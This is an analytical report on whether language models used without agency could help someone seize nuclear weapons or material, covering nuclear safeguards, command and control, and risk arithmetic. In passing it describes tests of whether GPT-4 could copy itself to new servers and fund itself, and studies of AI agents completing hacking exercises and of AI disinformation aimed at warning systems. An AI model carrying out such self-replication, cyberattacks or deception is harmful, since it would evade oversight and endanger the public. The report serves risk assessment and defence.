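# Could language models without agency help someone seize nuclear weapons, and how much does coding ability matter?

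## What the question asks

Help from a language model that can only answer questions probably wouldn't be enough for someone to seize nuclear weapons. On the public evidence up to late 2026, such a model could make parts of an attack easier to plan, but it can't give anyone physical access to a weapon or the authority to launch one, which are the hard parts. Coding ability helps with the steps that involve computers, and it matters more if the model can run the code itself.

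A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around such models. The leading models can now answer specialist science questions and write working software, so governments and developers worry that they might help people make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all published frameworks that tie a model's release to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

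Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, observe that AI researchers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological weapons, perhaps because progress seems to need nuclear expertise and secret information.

### Answering and acting

In this report, a language model without agency is one used only to answer questions or write text and code, while a person judges whether its output is right, decides what to do, and carries out every action. The model produces an answer by calculating which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, adding it, and repeating this until the answer is complete.

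An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a file or running code. The model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not count a system as an agent unless it has this loop.

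The same model can write a small program to tidy up a club's membership list either in a chat window or as an agent. In a chat window, the model writes the program, and a person copies it, runs it, pastes the error message back and asks for a correction. This may take several rounds, and the person has to know at least where to paste things. An agent runs the program, reads the error and corrects it without the person's help, perhaps ten times over.

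So agency describes how someone uses a model, not a kind of model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model, which predicts, from the system around it, which adds the interface, the filters and anything else the application needs. Agency also comes in degrees. The person in charge can make the surrounding program wait for approval before each command, or let it run for hours.

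A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is a borderline case, because it already uses a tool, sometimes several times in a row. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a product as an agent only if it can work towards a broad goal with little supervision, adapt to loosely worded tasks, make at least three tool calls on its own, and change things on a computer as well as read them. The last requirement matters most for an attack, because someone using a model that can only look things up has to make every change in the world themselves.

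The line between models with and without agency is less clear than these definitions suggest, because developers now train models specifically to plan in several steps and to use tools. Some of that training presumably carries over when the same model only answers questions, so a person who asks for a plan or a program in 2026 benefits from it even with every tool switched off.

Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often do damage when people act on their output, for instance by using malicious code, whereas an agent can do damage directly. In the first case, a person has to act before the harm occurs. This is a real safeguard against accidents, but a weak one when that person is the attacker.

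### What "seizing nuclear weapons" could mean

The phrase covers at least four outcomes, and a model might matter to a different degree in each.

| Outcome | What the attacker has at the end | Seizure in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a weapon | A finished weapon | Yes |
| Gaining the power to launch one | Control over a weapon that stays where it is | Yes |
| Obtaining material to build one | Plutonium or enriched uranium, with the weapon still to build | No |
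| Disturbing warning or communications | No weapon, but a government that may misjudge what is happening | No |

Someone stealing a nuclear weapon would mostly have to overcome guards, locks and distance. To gain the power to launch one, they would have to take over or deceive some part of nuclear command and control. This consists of the people, procedures and communications through which a state receives warning of an attack and authorises, uses or withholds its weapons.

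An attack that disrupts warning or communications systems could lead someone who already has nuclear weapons to use them by mistake, but it would not give the attacker a weapon. A European Leadership Network (2026) statement on fail-safe measures urges the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to commit to preventing both unauthorised and unintended use. The Future of Life Institute (2025) explains that misjudgement is a concern because one side's efforts to gain the ability to destroy the other's nuclear forces create great pressure to launch quickly and escalate a crisis. A false alarm that officials could sort out in a day is far more dangerous if they believe they cannot wait that long.

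Obtaining nuclear material is the part of the question with the best public analysis. Lackner and Kara write that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a crude device might be possible with information already public. They say this is why specialists regard access to the material as the main obstacle. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, reaches the same view and describes AI more as a possible accelerant of existing threats than as a source of new ones. The agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because both came out of the same 2025 workshops, which the Forum funded.

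If they are right, a model that only answers questions mainly supplies information, which was not the hardest thing for an attacker to get. It could still help an attacker make sense of scattered public information, and both documents treat that as a serious concern.

Both documents cover civilian material and facilities, not military weapons or the authority to launch them. They include sabotage of a power plant, which would be a catastrophe but would not give anyone a weapon. The nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues gave their participants was also about acquiring and moving nuclear material. The published evidence is therefore most complete for an outcome that is not strictly seizure of a weapon. On weapon theft and launch authority, outsiders have to reason from public information about safeguards and from how well models do at comparable tasks.

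### Who attacks, and what counts as help

A threat actor is a person, group or state that might attempt an attack, and analysts describe it by its skill, money and access. Three types are enough for most of the argument:

- A novice has a motive, a modest budget and no specialist training.
- A skilled criminal group has programmers, cash and experience of breaking the law, but usually no nuclear expertise.
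- A state has intelligence services, money and patience, and often its own nuclear scientists.

A model's explanations would probably help novices most, since they know the least, and add little for a state that can ask its own staff. A state might still save time if its experts could hand routine work to the model. Access also matters, so an employee with a pass and average computer skills may be closer to seizing a weapon than a brilliant outsider.

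Studies have to specify the actor before they can measure anything. For their nuclear scenario, Gupta and colleagues admitted only people who had completed at most two courses in nuclear science. Participants played a smuggler with a budget of $75,000, compared with $7,500 for the lone attacker in the other scenarios. A result for this smuggler does not apply to a state.

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. Lackner and Kara divide the chain into choosing a target, planning and building up skills, and carrying out the attack. The experts they consulted generally expected AI to help most before the attack is carried out, when the work is gathering and digesting information. They add that someone would probably still have to physically enter the most dangerous facilities. The bottleneck is the step that most limits the chance of success,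 and help with any other step may change very little.

Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with only the internet and ordinary software. Suppose someone can fix a dripping tap in two hours with videos and a plumbing forum, or in an hour and a half with a chatbot. The uplift is the half hour she saves. But if she needs a new washer and the shops are shut, she can't fix the tap, however well the chatbot explains the job.

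Judging whether a model is dangerous requires comparing its answers with what a search engine would have turned up, but people often see a good answer to an alarming question and skip that comparison. Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, studied a nuclear scenario in which specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 26 per cent of cases, well above the study's threshold of 10 per cent. Yet the plans people made with the model were not materially better than those made with a search engine. The scores are specialists' estimates of what would have worked, because nobody carried out the plans.

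The baseline is debatable. Some experts Lackner and Kara consulted pointed out that software could sift large amounts of data before the current generation of models. An attacker who already had such software would gain less from a chatbot than one who had only a browser.

### How the question has aged

In 2023, this question was about chatbots. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, most people used it in a chat window, and the weapons specialists who tested it asked it questions and judged the answers.

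Beth Barnes contrasted plain language models with agents in *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview about her team's tests of the model at the Alignment Research Center. She said a plain language model takes an input and returns an output from the knowledge it already has. It is good at summaries and short answers. With tools, she said, it can "take sequential actions." It can notice that it lacks a piece of information, find it, and decide what to do next based on what it found.

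In those tests, the team had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the web, so a person operated the browser, clicking where the model directed. It was still a test of an agent, because the model chose each step.

Barnes argued that most technologies can do only limited damage because a human has to decide when to use them, but that a power-seeking system running without a human in the loop lacks this limit. She therefore concentrated on agents, and her team tested whether a model could copy itself to new servers and pay its own costs. In 2023 she also acknowledged that such tests did not cover everything. A model might be hopeless at operating a computer but still have enough narrow scientific ability to help someone build a weapon. Such a model would pass her tests, and is the kind at issue here.

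Since then the products have changed. Staufer and colleagues found that 24 of the 30 agents in their index came out or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. Opinion on what agents could do in an attack changed a little more slowly. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI could assist at many steps of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out a long one without people.

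Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, show how quickly that kind of judgement becomes outdated. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave people practice hacking exercises, half of them with AI help from 2025 models, and almost nobody finished the harder ones either way. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then ran newer models as agents on the same exercises, and the agents solved each in under an hour. The loop explains only part of the gap, since some of it must come from better models, and the practice systems had no defenders watching. Even so, someone who had read only the first study would have badly misjudged what the technology could do a few months later.

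By late 2026, "without agency" describes one way of using a leading model. Users can often give the model tools by installing some software, so evidence that chat is safe does not show that the same model is safe with tools. The narrower question about chat still matters somewhat, because an agent needs a connection to whatever it is working on, and operators keep some of the most sensitive control systems physically separate from outside networks, behind an "air gap". An agent outside cannot connect to such a system, so anyone who wanted to act on it would first have to find another way in.

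## What protects nuclear weapons and where software enters

An air gap is one of several barriers around nuclear weapons, and most of the others have little to do with computers. An outsider would also have to get past armed guards, vetted staff who work in pairs, and codes that very few people hold. Software matters most in the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. Interference with those systems could be catastrophic even if it didn't give anyone a weapon.

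Nearly all the public detail comes from the United States, and other countries may do things differently. Shanahan (2025), a former US Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that in some of them the line between nuclear systems and ordinary military networks is even less clear than in the United States.

### Guards, pairs and codes

U.S. nuclear forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and they must never launch or detonate a weapon without one. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this the "always/never" requirement and describes it as a difficult balance. A lock that stops a thief can also stop a legitimate crew, so designers can't simply keep adding locks.

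A thief would first have to get past the guards. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, explains that protecting a weapon depends largely on giving guards time to respond. Patrols and sensors are meant to detect an intruder as far from the weapon as possible, and barriers then slow the intruder down so that guards can arrive and fight. If they lose the weapon, their standing instruction is to do whatever is necessary to regain control of it immediately. The department regularly tests these defenses with mock attacks.

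A would-be thief could learn the arrangement from a chatbot or from the handbook, which anyone can read online, but knowing it would not get him past the fence.

The staff are a barrier too. Before the department lets people near a weapon unescorted, it investigates their background, checks their health, employment record and qualifications, and interviews them. It keeps reviewing them for as long as they do the job. Even then, nobody may be near a weapon unless at least two certified people who understand the task are present, each able to notice if the other does something wrong.

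Engineers have built the same rule into machinery. On the Titan II, an American Cold War missile, two keys had to turn at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). An employee with a pass would therefore still need a colleague to help, or at least to be inattentive.

US warheads usually also have a coded lock. According to the U.S. Air Force, the best-known kind, the permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming or firing the weapon until someone enters an authorised code. A language model can't supply the code because it learned from text its developers could collect, and nobody publishes these codes.

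An older Department of Defense manual, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), describes such measures as ones that "prevent or delay unauthorized use". A lock on a stolen weapon gives the authorities time to find it, but outsiders cannot check how much time.

The warhead's wiring is another obstacle, though engineers designed it mainly to prevent accidents. Electrical gates keep power from reaching the parts needed for detonation. One gate opens only when a person enters a particular signal, which the weapon doesn't store. Another typically opens only if the weapon senses the motion expected on the way to its target.

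The Department of Defense requires the chance of an accidental detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's life in ordinary conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. These limits cover accidental detonation, not deliberate misuse by a skilled person.

### How an order reaches the crews

To launch a weapon from where it stands, someone would need an order that the crews accept. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, describes how a genuine order is given. Warning systems report a possible attack, and the president joins an emergency conference with military leaders, who assess the threat and explain the options. If he decides to use nuclear weapons, he identifies himself with unique codes, reportedly kept on a card he carries at all times. He then gives the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which runs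 US nuclear forces and prepares the weapons.

The US president doesn't need anyone else's agreement to order a nuclear strike, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers may question whether an order is legal, but the Congressional Research Service expects this to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The rule requiring two people therefore doesn't apply to the president's decision, and a forger would have to impersonate only him. That would be hard, because he keeps his codes with him and would normally be talking to his senior commanders when he used them.

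Authentication shows that the order came from the president, but it can't show that the warning he acted on was true.

Orders and warnings travel over networks that isolation only partly protects. The Frontier Model Forum lists air gaps among the barriers at civilian nuclear sites, where operators use them for critical control systems. A military command network is harder to isolate because it has to connect people in different countries, in aircraft and under the sea. Cortino and Murphy describe the American network as a collection of government and commercial links that has grown over decades, including both simple phone lines and highly classified links.

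### Which outcomes depend on software

These layers protect against each of the four outcomes to a different degree.

| Outcome | Physical and procedural layers | Layers that depend on software |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a weapon | Guards, barriers, staff checks, the two-person rule, forces to recover a stolen weapon | Alarms, cameras and entry systems |
| Gaining the power to launch one | Crews working in pairs, the president's codes, the lock on the weapon | Networks that carry orders, and equipment that helps to verify them |
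| Obtaining material to build one | Guards, barriers, staff checks | Alarms, entry systems and a site's digital controls |
| Disturbing warning or communications | Officers' judgement, a second kind of sensor, time to wait | Satellites, radars, data processing and communication links |

The division is rough, because an alarm is useful only if a guard responds. But the division shows why coding ability can't matter equally for all four.

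Software would be mostly peripheral to the theft of a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense wants its forces to detect intruders with patrols and direct observation as well as sensors, so people would still be watching if a thief interfered with the electronics. The thief would also have to remove a heavy, closely guarded object and keep it from the forces looking for it, which software can't do.

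Launch authority depends more on software, since orders pass through electronic systems. But breaking into a communications network would not give someone the president's codes or the lock codes, and they would also need human crews to act on a false order. US policy is to keep those crews in place. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that Congress declared in its defence act for 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the checking of orders or the requirement for positive human action in carrying them out. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in the same year that a human would be "in the loop" for every critical action.

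These are stated policies, which a future government could drop. But in 2026 they mean that an outsider who fully compromised the computers would still have to deceive several people.

Warning systems, by contrast, rely on software at every stage. Satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of launch, ground radars then follow its path, and computers turn the signals into information officers can read. Using two kinds of sensor provides some protection because officers can compare them. A fault or deception affecting only the satellites would not automatically appear on the radars.

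### What the Vienna workshops found

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held workshops for nuclear security specialists and AI developers, mainly on the third row of the table. The specialists named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of enough material for a possible nuclear device, and sabotage that releases a large amount of radiation from a facility. Both require access to guarded material or a guarded site, which explains why the Forum's January 2026 findings describe access to material as the main obstacle and say AI would mostly speed up an attempt.

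Civilian operators protect nuclear material much as the military protects weapons. They use several independent layers of security, so that no single failure lets an intruder through, and they guard the most dangerous material most strictly. The Forum regards these physical barriers as an advantage over biology and cybersecurity, where people who know how to cause harm often face fewer obstacles.

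The experts identified three abilities that might nonetheless wear the barriers down:

- **Combining public information.** A model might draw conclusions about a facility from scattered documents that few people would have the patience or training to read together.
- **Planning.** It might help someone to develop an attack plan, compare scenarios and revise the weak parts.
- **Deceiving staff.** It might write convincing false messages to employees, or help to find and exploit someone on the inside.

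A model can do all three without agency. A person could give it the documents, ask for a plan and send the messages himself. An agent would mainly save him the work of collecting material and trying things out.

The specialists worry most about information being combined, because part of a site's security depends on outsiders not knowing how it works. The nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety, which the Forum says carried less risk when people had to request documents and read through them by hand. Lackner and Kara add that information about one facility may reveal something about another of the same design, so an operator may not solve the problem by removing its own sensitive documents.

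They also report that a model's coding ability could help with cyberattacks on nuclear facilities, whether carried out alone or in support of a physical attack. This is the clearest way coding matters on the civilian side. They still see its role as a supporting one, because they expect an attacker to need physical access to the highest-risk sites.

These findings are expert opinion collected at workshops. The Forum calls its list of abilities preliminary and says they could "theoretically" erode existing protection. It also explains why better evidence is hard to get. Realistic details of threats and weaknesses are often secret, so a developer may not know what a dangerous answer would look like. Evaluators in biology can look for particular knowledge that is harmful in itself, but much of the harm in nuclear security would come from defeating fences, alarms and computer systems, which resemble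 those at other critical sites.

For this reason the Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the facilities may be more useful than concentrating on the models. Lackner and Kara also expect most of the responsibility to fall on the nuclear security community, partly because people can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Physical security, such as a locked door, works whichever model an intruder used. This conclusion is somewhat convenient for the AI companies that fund the Forum, but the argument about open-weight models still holds.

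The work covers only civilian sites and excludes weaknesses in AI that the facilities themselves use, for example in command, control and communications. Its conclusion about access to material therefore has little bearing on the military networks that carry warnings and launch orders, where an attacker might not need to go near a weapon.

### Are modern arsenals easier to attack?

Some specialists think physical protection is less reassuring than it seems, because nuclear forces increasingly run on digital systems. Hays writes that engineers are only now replacing many analog parts of US command and control. Analog equipment handles signals directly in its circuits and often has little or no software for an intruder to alter. Digital replacements are faster and easier to connect, but he warns that they bring new weaknesses in cyberspace and radio communications.

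The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that US nuclear command and control comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100, and that official descriptions leave out a far larger number of ordinary military networks that feed into these systems or could. According to Cortino and Murphy's history, the last significant upgrade was in the 1980s, so the current replacement programme is changing a great deal at once.

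Specialists call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or other links. A country that attacked a shared satellite to win a conventional battle might also damage its opponent's ability to detect a nuclear attack, and the opponent would have to guess which effect was intentional. The commercial links that Cortino and Murphy describe increase the number of companies whose security matters.

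A fault or malicious change can also enter a component through its supplier, before the military receives it. Hays says that securing the supply chain poses problems that were different or absent with the old analog equipment. Cortino and Murphy argue that designers need to think about security from the chips up.

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that military testers had routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in weapon systems under development, and that some officials had dismissed the results as unrealistic. The office didn't publicly disclose which assessments it had reviewed, so the report doesn't show how nuclear systems in particular would fare.

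Since then, the government has put the commander of Strategic Command in charge of the whole command-and-control enterprise, a 2018 change meant to deal with divided responsibilities. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) sets requirements against both unauthorised use and "denial of authorized use", which means stopping a weapon from working when the president has ordered its use. But Hays finds that too many responsibilities are still divided among organisations, and Cortino and Murphy report delays and cost overruns.

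Popular accounts can overstate the change. A speaker in Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke* describes a move from isolated systems with floppy disks to a world where "everything is online". Cortino and Murphy write more cautiously of "internet-like networks". A network can use the same kind of technology as the internet without being open to it. Such a network may still contain familiar kinds of software and mistakes, but an outsider has to reach it first.

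Governments keep the weaknesses they find secret, so independent researchers can't verify either the warnings or the reassurances, which makes the dispute hard to resolve. Secrecy also limits what an attacker can learn from a language model, since its training data will contain little about classified equipment. A state with spies could fill in some of the missing information, but a novice with a chatbot couldn't, and might have trouble telling a correct answer from an invented one.

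The likely effect of cyberattacks on the risk of war is disputed. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the existing ideas as "rife with contradictory suppositions". A government that doubts its weapons would work might use them early, but uncertainty about what a cyberattack would achieve might instead make everyone more careful.

Sceptics of digital arsenals have a good case that more software creates more ways for something to fail. Their case that it lets an outsider take control is weaker, because blocking a message is usually easier than forging one that passes every check, and changing the network doesn't remove the people and codes at the receiving end.

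An incident in 2010 illustrates the difference. US launch crews lost contact with about fifty nuclear missiles at once because of a technical fault, not an attack. Inkstick reports some evidence that the same computer error had taken missiles offline before. The fault gave nobody else control of the missiles, but it showed that one failure could affect many weapons together. That would be alarming in a crisis, when officials might reasonably suspect an enemy.

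### Why disruption could be enough

An attacker has to get past every layer to seize a weapon. He doesn't need officials' codes to cause a dangerous false alarm, because they would use their own, but he does need them to believe something false for long enough to act on it.

The short time available for a decision makes this plausible. According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might arrive in half that. Detection, the conference and the launch procedure take up part of this time, and some analysts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Shanahan notes that leaders might have days or weeks in other situations, which would give them a much better chance of discovering a mistake.

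The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Critics of prompt launch argue that a president who had responded to one within the 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war. They say that giving up prompt launch would force leaders to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous signals as an all-out attack. They also think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

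The defenders' second point is fair in peacetime but less reassuring in a war or severe crisis, when an all-out attack no longer seems absurd. An attacker would also have the most reason to interfere then. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI could disrupt orders or sensor data, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks on parts of the system might look like the start of a larger attack and possibly be blamed on the wrong country.

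A model without agency could add to the confusion by writing falsehoods. Shanahan suggests that adversaries could fake audio or video statements by political or military leaders, or use language models to tailor disinformation that affects public opinion, warning indicators or even messages inside the military. A person could spread this material without giving a model any tools. Coding ability would add little to a fake speech but would matter more for altering sensor data, which requires access to protected systems.

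Officials could check a fake speech against radar, since the speech wouldn't produce a missile track. Shanahan worries more about errors that reach leaders indirectly. He sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he expects AI to spread through the intelligence and planning tools around them. An analyst might use a language model to write a summary, another office might rely on that summary, and the leader who hears the conclusion might not know that AI shaped it. People under stress also tend to trust machines too much.

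Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing AI could contribute to nuclear war by speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. They are concerned with governments' own use of AI, which can be dangerous without an attacker. This is a separate problem from AI helping a criminal, but the two could combine, because a forged message is more dangerous if it reaches people who already have too much to read and too little time.

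Fear of disruption can also do damage before any disruption occurs. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the American think tank CSIS, defines strategic stability as the absence of any incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. That stability depends partly on each side being confident that it could retaliate after an attack. A government that suspects a cyberattack could disable its weapons may build more weapons or more kinds of them.

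Causing a false alarm would be a poor plan for most criminals, because they couldn't control what followed and would still have no weapon. A group that wanted a catastrophe might not mind. Perhaps more realistically, a state at war might cut its opponent's communications for ordinary military reasons, and the opponent might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike.

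## How much one easier step raises the chance of a whole attack

If a model doubles the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, it roughly doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but that chance would still be tiny. Anyone trying to seize a nuclear weapon would face guards, codes and crews as well as computers, so they would still very likely fail with better software alone. This reasoning holds only if the barriers are separate. An event that removed several of them at once could raise the risk far more than any improvement in coding.

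### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that the steps in an attack chain are independent, meaning that success at one says nothing about success at another. The chance of the whole attack is then the product of the chances of its steps:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

To get from there to expected harm, which is the average harm per year, analysts multiply again:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

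The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real system. An attacker must complete two software steps, with chances of success of 0.5 and 0.3, and get past three barriers that code can't affect, with chances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.001. The chance of completing both software steps is 0.15, and the chance of getting past all three barriers is one in two million. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these two, or 7.5 in 100 million.

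If a language model now helps with the code, the chances of the software steps rise to 0.9 and 0.6. Their product becomes 0.54, which is 3.6 times what it was, so the chance of the whole attack is also 3.6 times as high, at 27 in 100 million. The attacker would still succeed only about once in every 3.7 million attempts.

Against a target without the three barriers, the same help raises the chance of success from 15 per cent to 54 per cent, making success more likely than not. AI makes success 3.6 times more likely against both targets, so the ratio means little without the starting chance.

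Even flawless code would only raise both software chances to 1, which would bring the total to 50 in 100 million, less than seven times the original figure. Raising the chance of passing the hardest barrier from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would multiply the total by ten. That barrier has the most room for improvement, but a model can only raise the total this way if it can help with that barrier.

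### When the barriers fail together

Multiplying the chances of each step assumes that the steps are independent, which is a strong assumption. In a museum, for example, a single power cut could open an electronic lock, silence the alarm and send the guard away to check the fuse box. Multiplying a thief's usual chances of getting past each of the three would badly understate the risk on the night of a power cut.

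Suppose, in the invented example, that one shared failure has a 0.001 chance of removing all three barriers. If it does, the attacker needs only the software steps, so this route alone has a chance of 0.15 × 0.001, or 1.5 in 10,000. That is about 2,000 times the original figure, even though the attacker's coding is no better.

| Assumption about the barriers | Successes per 100 million attempts, without help | With help from a model |
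|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 7.5 | 27 |
| The same barriers, with a shared failure possible | About 15,000 | About 54,000 |
| No barriers | 15 million | 54 million |

Help with code multiplies the chance of a whole attack by 3.6 in every row, but the assumption about the barriers changes that chance by a factor of thousands. An analyst assessing the danger of a coding model may therefore learn more by studying the barriers than by measuring the model's coding ability more precisely.

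In this example, the shared failure adds as much to the chance of a successful attack as all three barriers failing independently, even if it happens only once in two million attempts. It would be hard to show that any organisation run by people is that reliable.

Multiplying the chances of each step still works without independence if each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For the three barriers, those chances are roughly 0.011, 0.14 and 0.67. An expert asked about the third barrier alone should say that an attacker would pass it about twice in a thousand attempts. If asked about an attacker who has already passed the other two, she should say two times in three, because that attacker has probably benefited from the shared failure. An evaluator who asks about each barrier alone and multiplies the answers will underestimate the chance of a whole attack.

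Public evidence doesn't settle how independent the barriers around real nuclear weapons are. Different people guard the weapons, hold the codes and crew the launchers, which is a reason to expect some independence. But barriers that rely on the same vetting or communications would share any weaknesses in them. Some shared failures, like the 2010 missile fault, don't help an attacker seize anything. The 0.001 chance is invented to illustrate the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any arsenal.

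### A product model of nuclear terrorism

Analysts multiplied chances this way long before chatbots. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) considered groups that try to get a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, by stealing it as outsiders, using an insider, buying it on a black market, or persuading a state to provide it. They then have to turn it into a working bomb and deliver it.

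His example assumes two capable groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. An attempt to acquire the weapon or material succeeds about one time in five, averaged over the four routes. A group that succeeds then has a 40 per cent chance of producing a working bomb and, if it does, a 70 per cent chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7) of ending in a nuclear explosion. Over ten years, the chance of at least one explosion is 29 per cent.

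Bunn called these values one plausible set, and noted that informed observers' estimates of the chance of such an attack within a decade ran from 1 to 50 per cent. No such attack has happened in the twenty years since, but that doesn't refute his estimate, because a 29 per cent chance per decade leaves about a 50 per cent chance of no attack in two decades.

Bunn's model can illustrate how expert advice might change the risk of an attack. If a language model raised the chance of producing a working bomb from 40 to 60 per cent, a hypothetical increase, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to 41 per cent. If governments also halved the chance of acquiring material by every route, the risk would fall to about 23 per cent, below the original 29 per cent. None of Bunn's factors is a software step, so coding ability could affect the risk only indirectly, for instance by making a theft easier.

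The factors in Bunn's model can also affect one another. Bunn expects groups to act opportunistically and to try more often when they think they can succeed. Help with one step might therefore increase the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. Even poor help might increase the number of attempts, if a chatbot's confident answer persuades someone that a hopeless plan is workable. Because thieves prefer sites with weak security, the worst-protected sites matter more than the average.

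Bunn warns that the choice of model structure usually introduces much more uncertainty than the values put into the model, though he doesn't try to measure that uncertainty. Adding the shared failure to the invented example is a change in structure, since it creates a second route to success without changing the original five numbers.

Even a very small chance of success can mean a large expected harm. Bunn put the cost of a terrorist nuclear explosion at $4 trillion. At that figure, the invented attack with independent barriers has an expected harm of $300,000 per attempt, and help with code raises it to almost $1.1 million. A government could reasonably care about that increase even though the attacker would almost certainly fail.

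### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to apply this arithmetic to AI. It presents nine models of cyberattack risk, ranging from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Two of the models cover sabotage of electricity networks, but none covers nuclear weapons.

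Each model uses the four factors in the formula for expected harm. To estimate the chance of success, the team split an attack into steps taken from a public catalogue of attackers' aims, keeping only steps whose failure would stop the attack. They first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no useful help from AI, then estimated how the factors would change with AI of different abilities.

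Their worked example is ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, aimed at small and medium-sized businesses. They assumed that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success. That gives roughly $102 million of harm a year without AI. Each attack has nine steps that could fail. They rated the chance of success at each step at between 50 and 90 per cent, but all nine succeed in only about one attempt in 16. A series of steps can therefore stop most attacks even if none is as hard as getting past a nuclear weapon's guards.

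The team measured the AI's ability with two sets of test tasks. One set consists of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text from a practice system, and the other consists of real software flaws. No data connect scores on such tests to the chance of a successful crime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, says that a direct link would be desirable but relies on expert judgement instead, as the nuclear power industry has done.

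The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. A single model required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the panel covered only the ransomware example.

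For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists. They also ran this simulated panel on the ransomware example to compare the two.

The simulated panel's estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the numbers of attackers and attempts and the harm per success were all 70 per cent lower, the total would be 37 times smaller. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, with a gap that could exceed a factor of ten.

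Nobody can say which panel was closer to the truth, because there is no record of actual harm to compare them with. The human experts disagreed with one another, and one of them, given a figure for attackers without AI, put the figure for AI-assisted attackers at a third of it. The five simulated experts agreed more closely, but that may be only because one language model played them all and they shared its assumptions. For the ransomware example with the AI of late 2025, the middle 90 per cent of results from the simulated panel ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

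Later work has not resolved this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) expresses cautious optimism about simulated panels, which are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper, also calls them promising, but leaves open whether even skilled human forecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

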